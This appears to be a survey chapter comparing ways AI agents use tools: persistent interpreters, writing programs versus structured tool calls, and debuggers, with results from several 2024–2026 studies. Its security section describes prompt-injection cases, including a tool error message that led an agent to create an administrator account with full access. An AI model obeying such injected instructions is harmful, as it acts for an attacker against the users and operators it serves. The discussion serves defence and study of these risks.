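### Using the interpreter as the main store of data

*CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan et al., 2026) makes a persistent Python session the agent's main data store and uses the model's context mostly for reasoning. The harness can place an object, such as a table of share prices, directly into the session and include only its name, type and description in the prompt. The model writes code that works on the object and has to print any part it needs to read. If the output is too long, the harness returns an error with an instruction to request a summary. The surrounding program can then take the finished table or chart data out of the session without converting it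 to text.

In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab apply a similar idea to long prompts. They store the user's entire prompt as a variable in a persistent interpreter, and the model writes code that examines parts of it or passes them to further model calls. This lets the system handle prompts longer than the model's context window.

Ran and colleagues tested CaveAgent with six models on Tau²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations for an airline and a shop. Average success was higher with CaveAgent than with the models' usual structured tool calls in 11 of 12 comparisons. The largest gain was for Qwen3-Coder on the shop tasks, from 41.2% to 54.7%. Several of the airline gains were no larger than the variation among the three runs. The models could not write code when using the ordinary tool calls, so these results do not show how much the persistent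 variables contributed.

Another test used 30 tasks on stock market data to compare CaveAgent with a version that kept its variables but could not exchange objects directly with the surrounding program. That version had to load data from files and print its results as text.

| Task type | CaveAgent | Without direct exchange of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Data queries | 100% | 80% |
| Data analysis | 100% | 100% |
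| Charts | 90% | 40% |

CaveAgent also used 51% fewer tokens on the queries, because it could leave large results in variables instead of printing them. This is good evidence for keeping bulky data out of the prompt, at least on tasks of this kind. Both versions kept their variables, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of clearing them.

Even with a persistent session, the model has to update the variables correctly. In two simulated scenarios of 40 turns each, one about smart home devices and one about a bank account, DeepSeek-V3.2 made no errors, but Qwen3-Coder was right only 81% of the time.

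### Variables compared with files

An agent can store data in files instead, which also keeps it out of the prompt and lets it survive a reset. Ran and colleagues argue that variables are faster to access and preserve an object's type and methods. A table in a file has to be loaded before the agent can sort or group it, and some objects, such as an open database connection, cannot be saved to a file at all. The researchers acknowledge that files are better for data that does not fit in memory and for work that has to continue after a restart.

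One experiment compared CaveAgent with an agent that had only a shell and instructions to save its results in files. The tasks involved smart devices, finance and online shopping.

| Model | CaveAgent: success | CaveAgent: tokens | Files: success | Files: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 504,000 | 98% | 1,727,000 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83% | 417,000 | 62% | 689,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 288,000 | 96% | 439,000 |

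CaveAgent used fewer tokens with all three models, but its success rate was clearly higher only with Qwen3-Coder, the smallest of the three. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences in success mean little.

Much of the extra token use came from the instructions rather than the files. The shell agent's prompt included about 2,400 tokens of guidance on saving and loading data, which the harness sent with every call. CaveAgent's instructions took about 580. On the finance tasks with Gemini, the shell agent used 184,000 prompt tokens and CaveAgent used 90,000, but 137,000 of the shell agent's tokens were repeated instructions. The rest of its transcript was shorter than CaveAgent's (47,000 tokens versus 67,000) because its results stayed on disk.

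If the shell agent had made the same calls with instructions as short as CaveAgent's, it would have used about 80,000 tokens, slightly fewer than CaveAgent. A model that already knows how to save and load files might need no more guidance than that. Caching would also reduce the cost of repeated instructions, which raw token counts don't reflect. Variables may therefore have only a small advantage over files for tasks like these, which used short records. Ran and colleagues expect a larger advantage with bigger datasets but have not tested this.

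## Is it better to call tools one at a time or to write a program that calls them?

Bulky results can also come from tools outside the interpreter, such as a company's order database or issue tracker. An agent can call these tools with structured requests and read each result in full, or it can write a program that calls them as functions and read only what the program prints. Developers call the second approach programmatic tool calling or code mode. Programs usually use far fewer tokens when a task involves many calls, and most current models write them at least as accurately as structured calls. But some models do much worse with programs if nobody has described what the tools return, and programs give an attacker more places to interfere.

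### One total from 50 records

Suppose a shop manager gives an agent 50 order numbers and asks for the total value of the refunded orders. The agent has a tool, `get_order`, that fetches one order.

With structured calls, the model requests the first order, the harness adds the whole record to the prompt, and the model requests the next one. After the last record, the model has to pick out the refunded orders and add up their amounts itself, and it may make a mistake.

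If each record takes 400 tokens, the 50 records fill 20,000 tokens of context. Because each call resends the earlier records, the model receives 400 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 510,000 tokens of records in total, before any savings from caching. Many models can request several tools at once. A model that requested all 50 orders in one response would receive the 20,000 tokens only once, but it would still have to filter the records and calculate the sum itself.

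With a program, the model writes this:

```python
total = 0
for order_id in order_ids:
    order = get_order(order_id)
    if order["status"] == "refunded":
        total += order["amount"]
print(total)
```

The records stay in the program's memory, Python does the arithmetic, and the model reads one number.

The tool can still run on the developer's side. According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the program runs in a container and pauses when it calls a function such as `get_order`. The developer's application receives the request, fetches the order and returns it to the program, so the order never enters the model's context. The developer chooses which tools a program may call. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar service for JavaScript programs. Each program starts without variables from earlier ones and can reach other systems only through the tools the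 developer has enabled.

Writing programs can also save tokens on tool definitions. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in 2024 for connecting agents to other software. Harnesses often put the definition of every connected tool into the prompt. In 2025, Anthropic suggested storing the definitions as files, so that an agent writing code could read only the ones it needed. In one illustrative example, an agent copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a customer record in Salesforce, and token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000.

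### CodeAct's results from 2024

Having models call tools by writing code became widely known through CodeAct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, comparing Python with JSON and a fixed text format. When a task needed only one call, most models did about as well with Python as with the other formats, or better.

Python had a larger advantage on 82 harder tasks, such as planning a trip, that usually required several calls to several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from 2023, solved 74.4% of them with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also took fewer steps with Python, averaging 5.5 compared with 7.7 for text and 7.6 for JSON. Python had or tied for the highest success rate with 12 of the 17 models, but others did better with another format. Claude Instant, for example, solved 20.7% with Python and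 31.7% with JSON.

These results are mainly of historical interest because all 17 models are long out of date. Wang and colleagues argued that models were more familiar with code than with structured calls because their training data contained so much code. Developers have since trained models extensively to make structured calls, so code's advantage could easily have disappeared.

### Do newer models write the calls correctly?

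*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. It used 309 entries from version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Programs did better than structured calls for ten models and equally well for one.

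The other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, did much worse with programs. They often wrote a line break as two characters, a backslash and the letter n, even though the instructions specifically told them to use real line breaks. These scripts failed with a syntax error, and the model scored zero on those entries.

Averaging the models' scores shows how much this one mistake matters:

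| Models | Structured calls | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 models that did as well or better with programs | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini | 81.0% | 57.4% |
| All 14 | 78.6% | 77.0% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that whether a model succeeds with programs depends on its generation. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fit this explanation, but GPT-5.4-mini had the problem even though it came out seven months after GPT-5-nano, a small model that did not. Developers should therefore test the specific model they plan to use. The experiment ended after a model's first script, whereas a normal harness would have returned the syntax error and let the model try again, so the three models might lose less in ordinary use.

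Programs did surprisingly badly in two categories that require several independent calls, where a loop should help. Average accuracy in these categories was 85.5% with structured calls and 71.4% with programs. The line-break mistake explains part of the gap, because scripts with several calls usually need several lines.

In a separate test with 7 to 48 independent calls, by contrast, 13 of the 14 models did at least as well with programs, though most scored 100% either way. GPT-5 scored 71.9% with structured calls, because it left some out when it had to list more than 13, and 96.9% with programs. Claude Sonnet 5 handled up to 70 structured calls perfectly but failed every time with 100, while its programs still made all 100 calls. Programs also used fewer tokens once there were about 26 calls. Below that, the longer instructions for writing programs used more tokens than the programs saved.

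The samples are small. The margin of error for each model on the main test is about 4 to 5 percentage points, so many of the individual gains could be due to chance. The additional tests had only 31 to 52 entries each, so their results are even less certain.

A more basic limitation for tasks like adding up refunds is that the functions in this benchmark only returned the arguments they had received. In one task, the model had to calculate a circle's circumference with one tool and pass the result to another. Its program called the first tool, ignored the result, and calculated the circumference itself. The experiment therefore shows that most newer models can write the calls correctly, but not that they can write programs that handle real results.

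### What happens when the tools return data

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested programs that did have to use the results. Rai pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before the final test. Three open models worked in a simulated company with 42 tools for services such as billing, chat and server logs. They had to follow records from one service to another, add up invoices, or take an action if a condition was met. The grader checked the final state of the simulated company rather than the model's answer.

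Each model attempted 119 task instances in each form:

| Model | Success: structured calls | Success: programs | Tokens per task: structured calls | Tokens per task: programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Models used 70% to 90% fewer tokens when they wrote programs to call tools than when they called tools one at a time. Success rates also rose by 13.4 percentage points for Qwen and 19.3 for Nemotron. Gemma's rose by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

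Part of the token saving came from sending fewer tool definitions. The agent with structured calls received all 42 definitions in every prompt, while the agent writing programs searched for the ones it needed. But shorter tool lists cannot explain the whole difference, because programs still used 62% to 72% fewer tokens when Rai ran both forms with a small model that selected the relevant tools in advance. Adding that small model to the program-writing agent produced no significant improvement over programs alone.

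The 119 instances came from only 21 templates, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Rai's main measure was the success rate minus 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens and 0.002 for every second. After adjustment for the shared templates, this measure still clearly favoured programs for Qwen and Nemotron, but not for Gemma.

In a small extra test of ten tasks with Qwen, the advantage of programs grew with the number of tools. With 200 tools, structured calls used about 148,000 tokens per task and programs about 7,800. With 2,000 tools, the tool definitions no longer fitted into Qwen's context window, so structured calls failed completely, while programs still solved nine of the ten tasks. Loading definitions only when needed would presumably have avoided the worst of these problems for structured calls too.

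The experiment ran in a simulation, with tools that responded instantly and compressed versions of fairly small models. It is good evidence that programs can save a lot of tokens on tasks of this kind, but the exact percentages probably won't carry over to real services.

### Writing code before seeing the data

The model writes the refund program before it has seen any orders, so it has to assume that each one has a field called `amount`. If the field is called `total`, Python stops with an error and the model can correct the name. A more cautious-looking line, `order.get("amount", 0)`, would be worse, because it would count every missing amount as zero and the program would report a total of 0 without any error. If the amounts are in cents and the program treats them as dollars, the total would be 100 times too high. An agent using structured calls sees the first record before it has to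 interpret anything.

To measure how much this matters, Rai ran the same 119 instances a second time without the handwritten notes in the programs' tool descriptions. Those notes had covered what each tool returned, such as the names and types of the fields. Without them, each tool's output was described only as a dictionary or a list.

| Model | Programs with notes | Programs without notes | Structured calls |
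|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.2% | 97.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 89.1% | 66.4% | 86.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 55.5% | 16.0% | 36.1% |

Without a description of the return values, success with programs fell by 22.7 points for Gemma and 39.5 for Nemotron, leaving both well below their results with structured calls. A few lines of documentation therefore determined whether programs were the better choice for these two models. Qwen lost only 1.7 points, which could be chance. Earlier comparisons that omitted these descriptions may have underestimated programs.

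An agent can avoid guessing which fields a tool returns by fetching one order and printing it before writing the loop. Rai allowed up to three program runs per task, so the models could have done this, but Gemma and Nemotron still failed far more often without the notes. Developers can help by documenting the return values. OpenAI lets them specify the expected fields in a tool's definition, and recommends structured calls if nobody knows in advance what a tool will return. Rai wrote the notes by hand and refined them on practice tasks, so it is unclear how much standard documentation of return values would help.

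Another drawback of a long program is that the model may write many lines that depend on an early wrong guess before anything runs. *Executing as You Generate* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each Python statement as soon as the model finishes writing it. Stopping the model at the first error raised the success rate of its next attempt by up to 44.3 percentage points on data tasks. Sun and colleagues think this is because the model no longer sees the faulty code it would have written after the error. The system waits for the complete program if the code changes files or uses the network, so many programs that call outside tools would not benefit.

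### Which tasks suit which form

A program helps most when the agent can plan the calls in advance. Anthropic reports that programs reduced input tokens by about 38% on a benchmark with 75 project-management tools, without changing accuracy. But on the customer service conversations of Tau²-bench, programs left scores unchanged and raised costs by about 8%. The agent makes only one or two calls per turn in these conversations, so a program has little to combine, and starting a container and writing a script add to the cost.

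Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, found a similar pattern on 34 tasks with three older GPT models. Programs used fewer tokens and less time on average, and the results were usually about as good. Most tasks needed a single program run, while calling tools one at a time often took dozens of turns. But programs did worse on some tasks involving three services because the model had left out a condition when it planned the whole job. An agent making one call at a time could sometimes notice such a problem and recover. Calling tools one at a time also sometimes worked better for open-ended tasks, such as summarising Wikipedia articles or Reddit discussions, where each result affects what to look for next.

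Coding agents usually have a third option, the shell. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared the shell with calling tools one at a time and with writing programs that call them, using two sets of simulated office work. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks in a software company, and APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. The programs could only call tools from a fixed list, while the shell could run any command. The table shows the average score and, in brackets, the tokens per task.

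| Tasks and model | Structured calls | Programs | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 44.9% (945,000) | 52.9% (406,000) | 69.4% (264,000) |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% (465,000) | 45.1% (242,000) | 67.1% (377,000) |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 41.1% (397,000) | 40.1% (337,000) | 48.5% (215,000) |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% (328,000) | 37.8% (256,000) | 44.6% (176,000) |

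Programs used fewer tokens in all four comparisons but clearly improved the score in at most one. They also failed more often. On TheAgentCompany, 65% of the programs ran successfully, compared with 93% of the structured calls. The two rates are not quite comparable, because one mistake can make a program with several calls count as a failure.

The shell scored highest every time, probably more because of what the shell can do than because of how the model writes its requests. A shell command can process a file or contact a service in ways that the fixed list of tools did not cover. The agents also used the shell much like a programming language. At least 94% of their commands had features such as loops, several lines of code, or pipes that pass one program's output to another.

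A coding agent with a shell therefore already writes small programs for much of its work on files and tests. Yang and colleagues found that restricting agents to `execute_code` left their pass rates unchanged, which also suggests that choosing between tool calls and programs matters little for this work. The choice matters more when the agent needs data from outside the project, such as 50 customer records or the last thousand error reports.

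### How programs change the security risks

Tool results may contain prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions. A program can reduce this risk. If someone hides an instruction in the notes of one of the 50 orders, the refund program prints only the total, so the model never reads the instruction.

But Anthropic warns that a program can also run text as code if it executes or interprets what a tool returns. For example, if the agent's program inserts a customer's name into a shell command, and the name contains a second command, the shell could run that command too.

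Felendler and colleagues list 16 kinds of attack on agents that write programs, including misleading file names that the agent reads while looking for tools and attempts to break out of the sandbox. They tried four of these attacks with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a simulated database that controls access to doors. In the most serious one, the user asked who could open door C, and a tool returned an error message containing an instruction to create an administrator account. The agent read the message while repairing its program, and the repaired program created the account and gave it full access before answering the question.

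A sandbox would not have prevented this, because the program only called tools it was allowed to use. Felendler and colleagues therefore recommend additional checks, such as inspecting the code before it runs and using a separate model to look for instructions in tool descriptions, results and error messages. These defences, combined with a container, stopped all four attacks in every trial. The trials did not include attackers who knew about the defences.

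Felendler and colleagues consider the administrator attack specific to agents that write programs. This is doubtful, because a model making structured calls also reads error messages and could call the same tools. In Rai's test of injected instructions with Qwen, attacks succeeded in 14.8% of runs with structured calls and 9.3% of runs with programs. The test covered only six tasks, and the difference could be due to chance. It is unclear whether attacks succeed more often against agents that write programs, even though those agents can be attacked in more ways.

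Programs also make it harder for a person to supervise an agent's actions. Someone who approves one structured call knows what will happen, but a program can take 50 actions after a single approval, and some of them may depend on data that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI recommends structured calls by default for actions that change something or need approval, and says the application should check permissions for every call a program makes. In the shop, the agent could use a program to work out which customers are owed a refund, then request each payment separately so the manager can approve it.

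## Does a debugger show an agent more than running the program does?

When an agent starts a program from a shell, the program normally runs to the end, and the agent sees only what it printed. A debugger can show the agent more, because it can pause the program partway and display the value of any variable. But experiments suggest that an agent with a shell gains little from a plain debugger. The clearest improvements came from systems that put extra software, or a second agent, between the model and the debugger.

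### Pausing a program to look inside

A breakpoint is a place in the code where the debugger should pause. Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *debug-gym*, give the example of a Python program that loads a table of passengers on the Titanic and calculates the median fare. Line 10 asks for a column called `Price`, and the program stops with the error `KeyError: 'Price'`. An agent could investigate with pdb, the debugger that comes with Python. Slightly shortened, the session looks like this:

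```
(Pdb) b 10
(Pdb) c
-> median = df["Price"].median()
(Pdb) p df.columns
Index(['pclass', 'survived', 'name', ..., 'prix', ...])
```

The command `b 10` sets a breakpoint at line 10, `c` runs the program up to that point, and `p` prints a value. The column turns out to have a French name, `prix`. The agent could have learned this by adding one line above line 10 and running the program again:

```python
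print(df.columns)
```

The print statement is at least as easy for checking a single fact. The debugger is more useful if the answer raises another question, because the program is still paused. The agent can inspect other variables, run the next line, or view the call stack (the function calls in progress) to see how the program got there. It can also change a variable and let the program continue. A debugger can stop inside a function while its local variables still exist, whereas an agent using a live interpreter usually calls the function and gets back only the result.

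To use print statements, the agent must edit a file, rerun the program and remove the extra lines afterwards. But one run can print 20 values, while a debugger may need 20 commands to show them, and the model often has to respond after each one.

*Debug2Fix* (Garg and Huang, 2026) describes a bug where a debugger helped an agent. A user of Faker, a Python library that generates fake data, asked for a random date up to a week ago and got an error about an empty date range. Without a debugger, the agent kept adding print statements, then rewrote the test and submitted a wrong fix. With a debugger, the agent stepped through the code and saw that a function meant to return the current time had returned 1 January 1970. A print statement in that function would have shown the same date, but the agent would have had to know to put it there.

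Developers can already let agents use a debugger in ordinary coding tools. JetBrains' *Agentic debugging* explains how agents such as Claude and Codex can set breakpoints, step through code and inspect variables in the company's IntelliJ IDEA editor.

### Experiments in which debuggers helped

Yuan and colleagues built debug-gym to test whether models could use pdb. They gave agents 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, and let them read the tests. One agent could view files, rewrite lines and run the tests. A second could also use pdb from the start, and a third could use it only after five attempts at a fix. The table shows average success over three runs for four of the models.

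| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

These are large gains for three of the models, but the agent without pdb had no shell, so it had to put a snippet into the project's files before running it. Since pdb can evaluate any Python expression, adding it also let the agent run snippets directly. In a separate test on short programs, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used pdb to check whether `round(10.225, 2)` equals 10.23, which an agent with a shell could do in one line. The comparison with and without pdb therefore can't separate the value of a debugger from the value of running code freely.

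*InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two agents. One investigates the bug in a debugger and reports the cause, and the other writes the patch. The investigating agent can also test a repair while the program is paused. In one case, a program failed to convert some text to whole numbers. The agent paused it, printed the variable, and found a list nested inside another list. It flattened the list in memory and let the program continue. The program finished without an error, so the agent recommended that change before anyone had edited a file.

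The main test used 607 faulty programs that the model Qwen2.5-Max had written. InspectCoder repaired 67.9% of them, and the best competing method, a version of LDB, repaired 64.6%. LDB runs the program and automatically records the values of variables, so this comparison comes closer to showing what a debugger adds to running the program. The difference was 20 programs, and each method had only one full run, so the difference could partly be chance. On 151 harder problems from programming competitions, InspectCoder repaired 19 programs and LDB repaired 12.

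Debug2Fix gives the debugger to a subagent, a second copy of the model with its own instructions and context. The main agent asks it a question, such as what value a variable has at a certain line. The subagent then has up to 25 steps to find out, and returns an answer with the values it observed. It cannot edit files. Garg and Huang tested several arrangements on 186 bugs in Java projects:

| Tools | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
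|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tools | 60.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Debugger given directly to the main agent | 60.8% | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| Optional debugging subagent | 64.0% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| No editing until the agent has used the subagent | 73.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

The last arrangement improved success by 10 to 13 percentage points over an agent that already had a shell, unlike the one in debug-gym. But it also required the main agent to investigate before editing, let it hand the investigation to a subagent with a fresh context, and usually led the two agents to do more work in total. With GPT-5, average token use per bug rose from 347,000 to 995,000, though with Sonnet it rose by only about 13%. Garg and Huang did not test a subagent that had a shell instead of a debugger, so some or even most of the gain might come from the extra investigation.

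Garg and Huang also tried the optional subagent on 400 issues from Python projects. GPT-5 used it on 61% of the issues, and its success rate rose from 31.2% to 36.2%. Sonnet used it on only 8%, and its success rate hardly changed (39.6% and 40.4%). They suspect that some models are confident enough with Python to rely on reading the code or adding print statements.

### Why plain debugger access often fails

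A debugger's state limits which commands make sense. After a crash, for instance, an agent can examine the variables but cannot set a breakpoint and resume the program. InspectCoder handles this with a layer of software that tracks the state, rejects invalid commands with an explanation, and shortens the output. Without that layer, the repair rate fell from 67.9% to 25.7%. The model sent commands that the debugger could not accept, got stuck in loops of errors, and lost track of the relevant information in the long output.

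When the model only predicted what a debugger would print, it repaired 58.9%. Direct access to a debugger therefore gave much worse results than no debugger, at least for a model from early 2025 that had probably been trained on few examples of agents using one.

Direct access did less harm in Garg and Huang's experiment, but Sonnet's success still fell by 11 points. The agent used the debugger on only 17 of the 186 bugs, and it fixed 14 of those, compared with 11 when it had only its normal tools. The drop must therefore have come from the other bugs. The longer list of tools may have distracted the model, or the single run may have been unlucky.

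Even when an agent operates a debugger correctly, stepping through code line by line is expensive. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, compared three versions of one agent on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. All three could edit files and use a shell. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results were:

| Added tool | Issues resolved | Average cost per issue |
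|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | $1.02 |
| pdb | 55.8% | $1.62 |
| Function traces | 63.8% | $1.28 |

The agent with pdb tried to use the debugger on 191 issues and gave up in 53% of those attempts. On one issue in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, it sent 29 debugger commands without making clear progress.

A function trace gives the agent the history of one function call in a single response. It lists the arguments, each line that ran, the variables that line changed, and the return value. The agent can set a breakpoint on a function, look at the calls it made, and move backwards as well as forwards. In the Astropy case, a trace shows that one line fills part of a table with ones when it should copy in the values the function received. To keep traces short, the software shows only the first and last passes through a long loop.

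Function traces led to 40 more resolved issues than pdb, a difference that is probably too large to be chance even though each version was run only once. They also helped GPT-4o, which resolved 36.2% of issues with traces, 31.2% with pdb and 32.6% with neither. Agents can evidently benefit from seeing what happens inside a program, but a plain debugger gives them too little information at a time, since they need a model call for each request.

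### Replacing the shell with a debugger

All these systems added a debugger to an agent that had other tools. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, instead gave one agent a shell and another a debugger but no shell, and kept almost everything else the same. Both agents had the same tools for browsing and editing files and running tests. The debugger agent could also run limited Python scripts for setup.

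The researchers ran each agent three times on all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified with two open models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They let the agents read the failing tests, which the benchmark normally hides, and removed the version history after an early shell agent found the official fix in it. Each attempt had up to ten rounds of 50 turns. In each round, the debugger agent had to use the debugger successfully before it could edit, because early versions often changed code without looking at any values.

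The table shows the average success rate of single runs and the estimated share of issues that at least one run in a pair would solve.

| Runs | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| One with the shell | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| One with the debugger | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| Two with the shell | 62.7% | 64.7% |
| Two with the debugger | 55.9% | 47.8% |
| One with each | 60.3% | 60.0% |

The shell was better by 7 points with Nemotron and 16 with GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS also used about twice as many tokens per solved issue with the debugger.

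With both models, running the shell agent twice solved more issues than running the shell agent and the debugger agent once each. The debugger agent therefore did not make up for its lower average by solving issues that the shell agent missed.

### Estimating what a pair of runs would solve

Three runs of each agent allow nine mixed pairs per issue, one for each combination of a shell run and a debugger run. A pair fails only if both runs fail. If the shell agent solves an issue in *s* of its three runs and the debugger agent in *d* of its three, the estimated chance that a mixed pair succeeds is:

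1 − (3 − *s*)(3 − *d*) / 9

For two shell runs, the estimate uses the three different pairs that the shell runs can form:

1 − (3 − *s*)(2 − *s*) / 6

Suppose the shell agent solves an issue in two of three runs and the debugger agent in one of three. The shell agent has one failed run and the debugger agent has two, so both runs fail in two of the nine mixed pairs, and the estimate for a mixed pair is 7/9. Any two of the three shell runs include at least one success, so the estimate for a pair of shell runs is 1.

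That estimate of 1 can be higher than the true probability that at least one of two shell runs succeeds. If the agent has a 2/3 chance of solving the issue on each run, that probability is 8/9. Three runs give an estimate of 0, 2/3 or 1, depending on how many succeed, and these estimates average 8/9 over many repetitions. Magnuson and colleagues show that the formula for mixed pairs is also correct on average, provided the runs are independent. They then average the estimates over all 500 issues, which cancels out much of the error in the individual estimates.

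The method would reveal tools that complement each other. If the shell agent never solved an issue and the debugger agent always did, a mixed pair of runs would score 1 on it and a pair of shell runs would score 0.

### How single runs made the tools look complementary

When each agent tries each issue only once, luck can easily look like a special ability. If both agents solve an issue half the time, there is a 25% chance that only the debugger agent succeeds on it and a 25% chance that only the shell agent does. Over hundreds of issues, each agent will appear to have its own specialty even if the two are equally good at everything.

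The same thing happens when an agent runs twice with the same model and tools. Two shell runs with Nemotron solved 62.7% of the issues between them, and 50.7% were solved in both runs. The outcomes therefore differed on 12% of the issues, or about 60 of the 500. With GPT-OSS, they differed on 16%.

Magnuson and colleagues had seen such a pattern in their pilot study, which ran four kinds of agent once each. Each kind solved a few issues that the others missed, and Nemotron scored slightly higher with the debugger (57.0%) than with the shell (55.6%). When the researchers later combined three runs per agent, the number of issues solved with only one tool fell considerably. Chance may not explain the whole change, however. Nemotron averaged 49.6% with the debugger in the main study, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 points between runs, so a score of 57.0% would be surprising unless the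 setup had also changed.

Earlier evidence for debuggers has the same problem. InspectCoder repaired 33 programs that none of four competing methods repaired, but each method was run only once.

In another test, Magnuson and colleagues gave the agent both tools. It solved 58.1% of the issues with Nemotron and 57.9% with GPT-OSS, compared with 56.7% for the shell alone. Adding the debugger did not lower the score, which suggests that the debugger-only agents did worse mainly because they had no shell. Xiang and colleagues found a very similar gain of 0.8 points with pdb.

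The study provides less evidence about difficult bugs. The official fix changed three or more files in only 22 of the 500 issues, too few to show whether a debugger helps more when a bug involves many parts of a program. The benchmark may also contain few bugs in long-running programs, where pausing the program to inspect it is most useful.

### When the model can find the fault by reading

An agent needs neither a shell nor a debugger if the model can tell what is wrong by reading the code. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this is possible. Starting from 144 correct solutions to problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site, the team created 610 faulty programs, each with one expression changed, for example a plus replaced with a minus. They gave three recent models each program and a description of what it should do, and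 asked them only to name the faulty line, not to repair it.

Without running anything, Luna 6 found 98.2% of the faults, Qwen 3.8 found 98.8%, and Sol 6.1 found 99.9%, so a debugger could barely improve on these results.

The models might have remembered some of these solutions from their training, so the researchers also rewrote the faulty programs without changing their behaviour. They renamed variables, added code that had no effect, and restructured loops and conditions, which produced 3,022 further programs. Each model worked on these in three setups: with the code alone, with optional tools for running scripts and using a debugger, and with the same tools plus an instruction to use them actively.

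| Model | Code only | Tools optional | Tools encouraged | Increase in tokens when encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 27.0 times |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 14.7 times |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 18.4 times |

Encouraging the models to use the tools removed about 60% of Luna's and Qwen's errors, but this was only 1 or 2 faults in every 100. Because of caching, the cost rose less than the token count, to between 3.4 and 5.0 times as much. Sol without tools was more accurate and faster than the other two models with a debugger.

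Some of the rewritten conditions contained a double negative, which looks suspicious but doesn't change what the program does. Luna and Qwen blamed one of these harmless conditions in about 70% of their new errors on the two sets of programs with restructured loops and conditions. A model that runs the program can see that the condition works as intended.

Models rarely chose the debugger to do this, using it in only 0.2% to 6.2% of runs on the rewritten programs when the tools were optional. Sol and Qwen nearly always ran a short script instead, and Luna used no tool in 88% of its runs. Encouragement led to far more debugging but improved accuracy by at most 0.6 points over optional use. This suggests that most of the benefit came from running the program, but nearly half of Luna's gain with optional tools came from runs in which it used none.

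Daxerer and colleagues did not test a version with scripts but no debugger, so they could not separate the debugger's effect from that of the scripts. Their programs were also unusually easy to check. Even for the hardest problems, half of the original solutions had 19 lines or fewer. Each faulty program had exactly one fault, and the description specified precisely what the code should do. In a large project, a model may not know which of a thousand files to read, and the issue may not specify the correct behaviour. The near-perfect scores therefore don't show that agents can skip running code in ordinary software work.

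### Would training on debuggers change the result?

Part of the shell's advantage may come from training rather than from the tools themselves, because most models have probably had much more practice with shells than with debuggers. Programmers often publish code, commands and error messages, but seldom a record of where they paused a program and what they looked at next. Companies also train coding models on tasks they solve through a shell. Nemotron's training drew on material from SWE-bench Verified, so some of its skill with the shell may come from practice on the same issues.

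There is some evidence that models can learn to use a debugger better. According to Magnuson and colleagues, *SWE-PDB* (Liu, Hu and Xia, 2026) found that models with access to pdb seldom used its commands for inspecting a running program, but that training significantly improved both their use of the debugger and their performance.

This makes it risky to assume that today's results will hold for future models. But an improvement after training doesn't by itself show that the debugger is the better tool, because practice on similar bugs with a shell might have improved the models just as much. Newer models also seem to handle debuggers more reliably than the one in the InspectCoder experiment. Luna and Sol used the debugger in every run when Daxerer and colleagues encouraged them to, and their accuracy did not collapse. They used structured tools rather than raw pdb commands, so better models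 and better tools may both have contributed.

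## Does running code lead to more correct repairs?

Strong coding agents fix almost as many ordinary bugs without running the project's code as with it, at least on public benchmarks. In the most direct experiment, two commercial agents' success rates fell by about one percentage point when they could not run the code. Another comparison found drops of 3 to 14 points, so the effect may be larger. Running code seems to matter much more in machine-learning work, where nobody can tell how well a program performs without running it.

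### How often agents run tests

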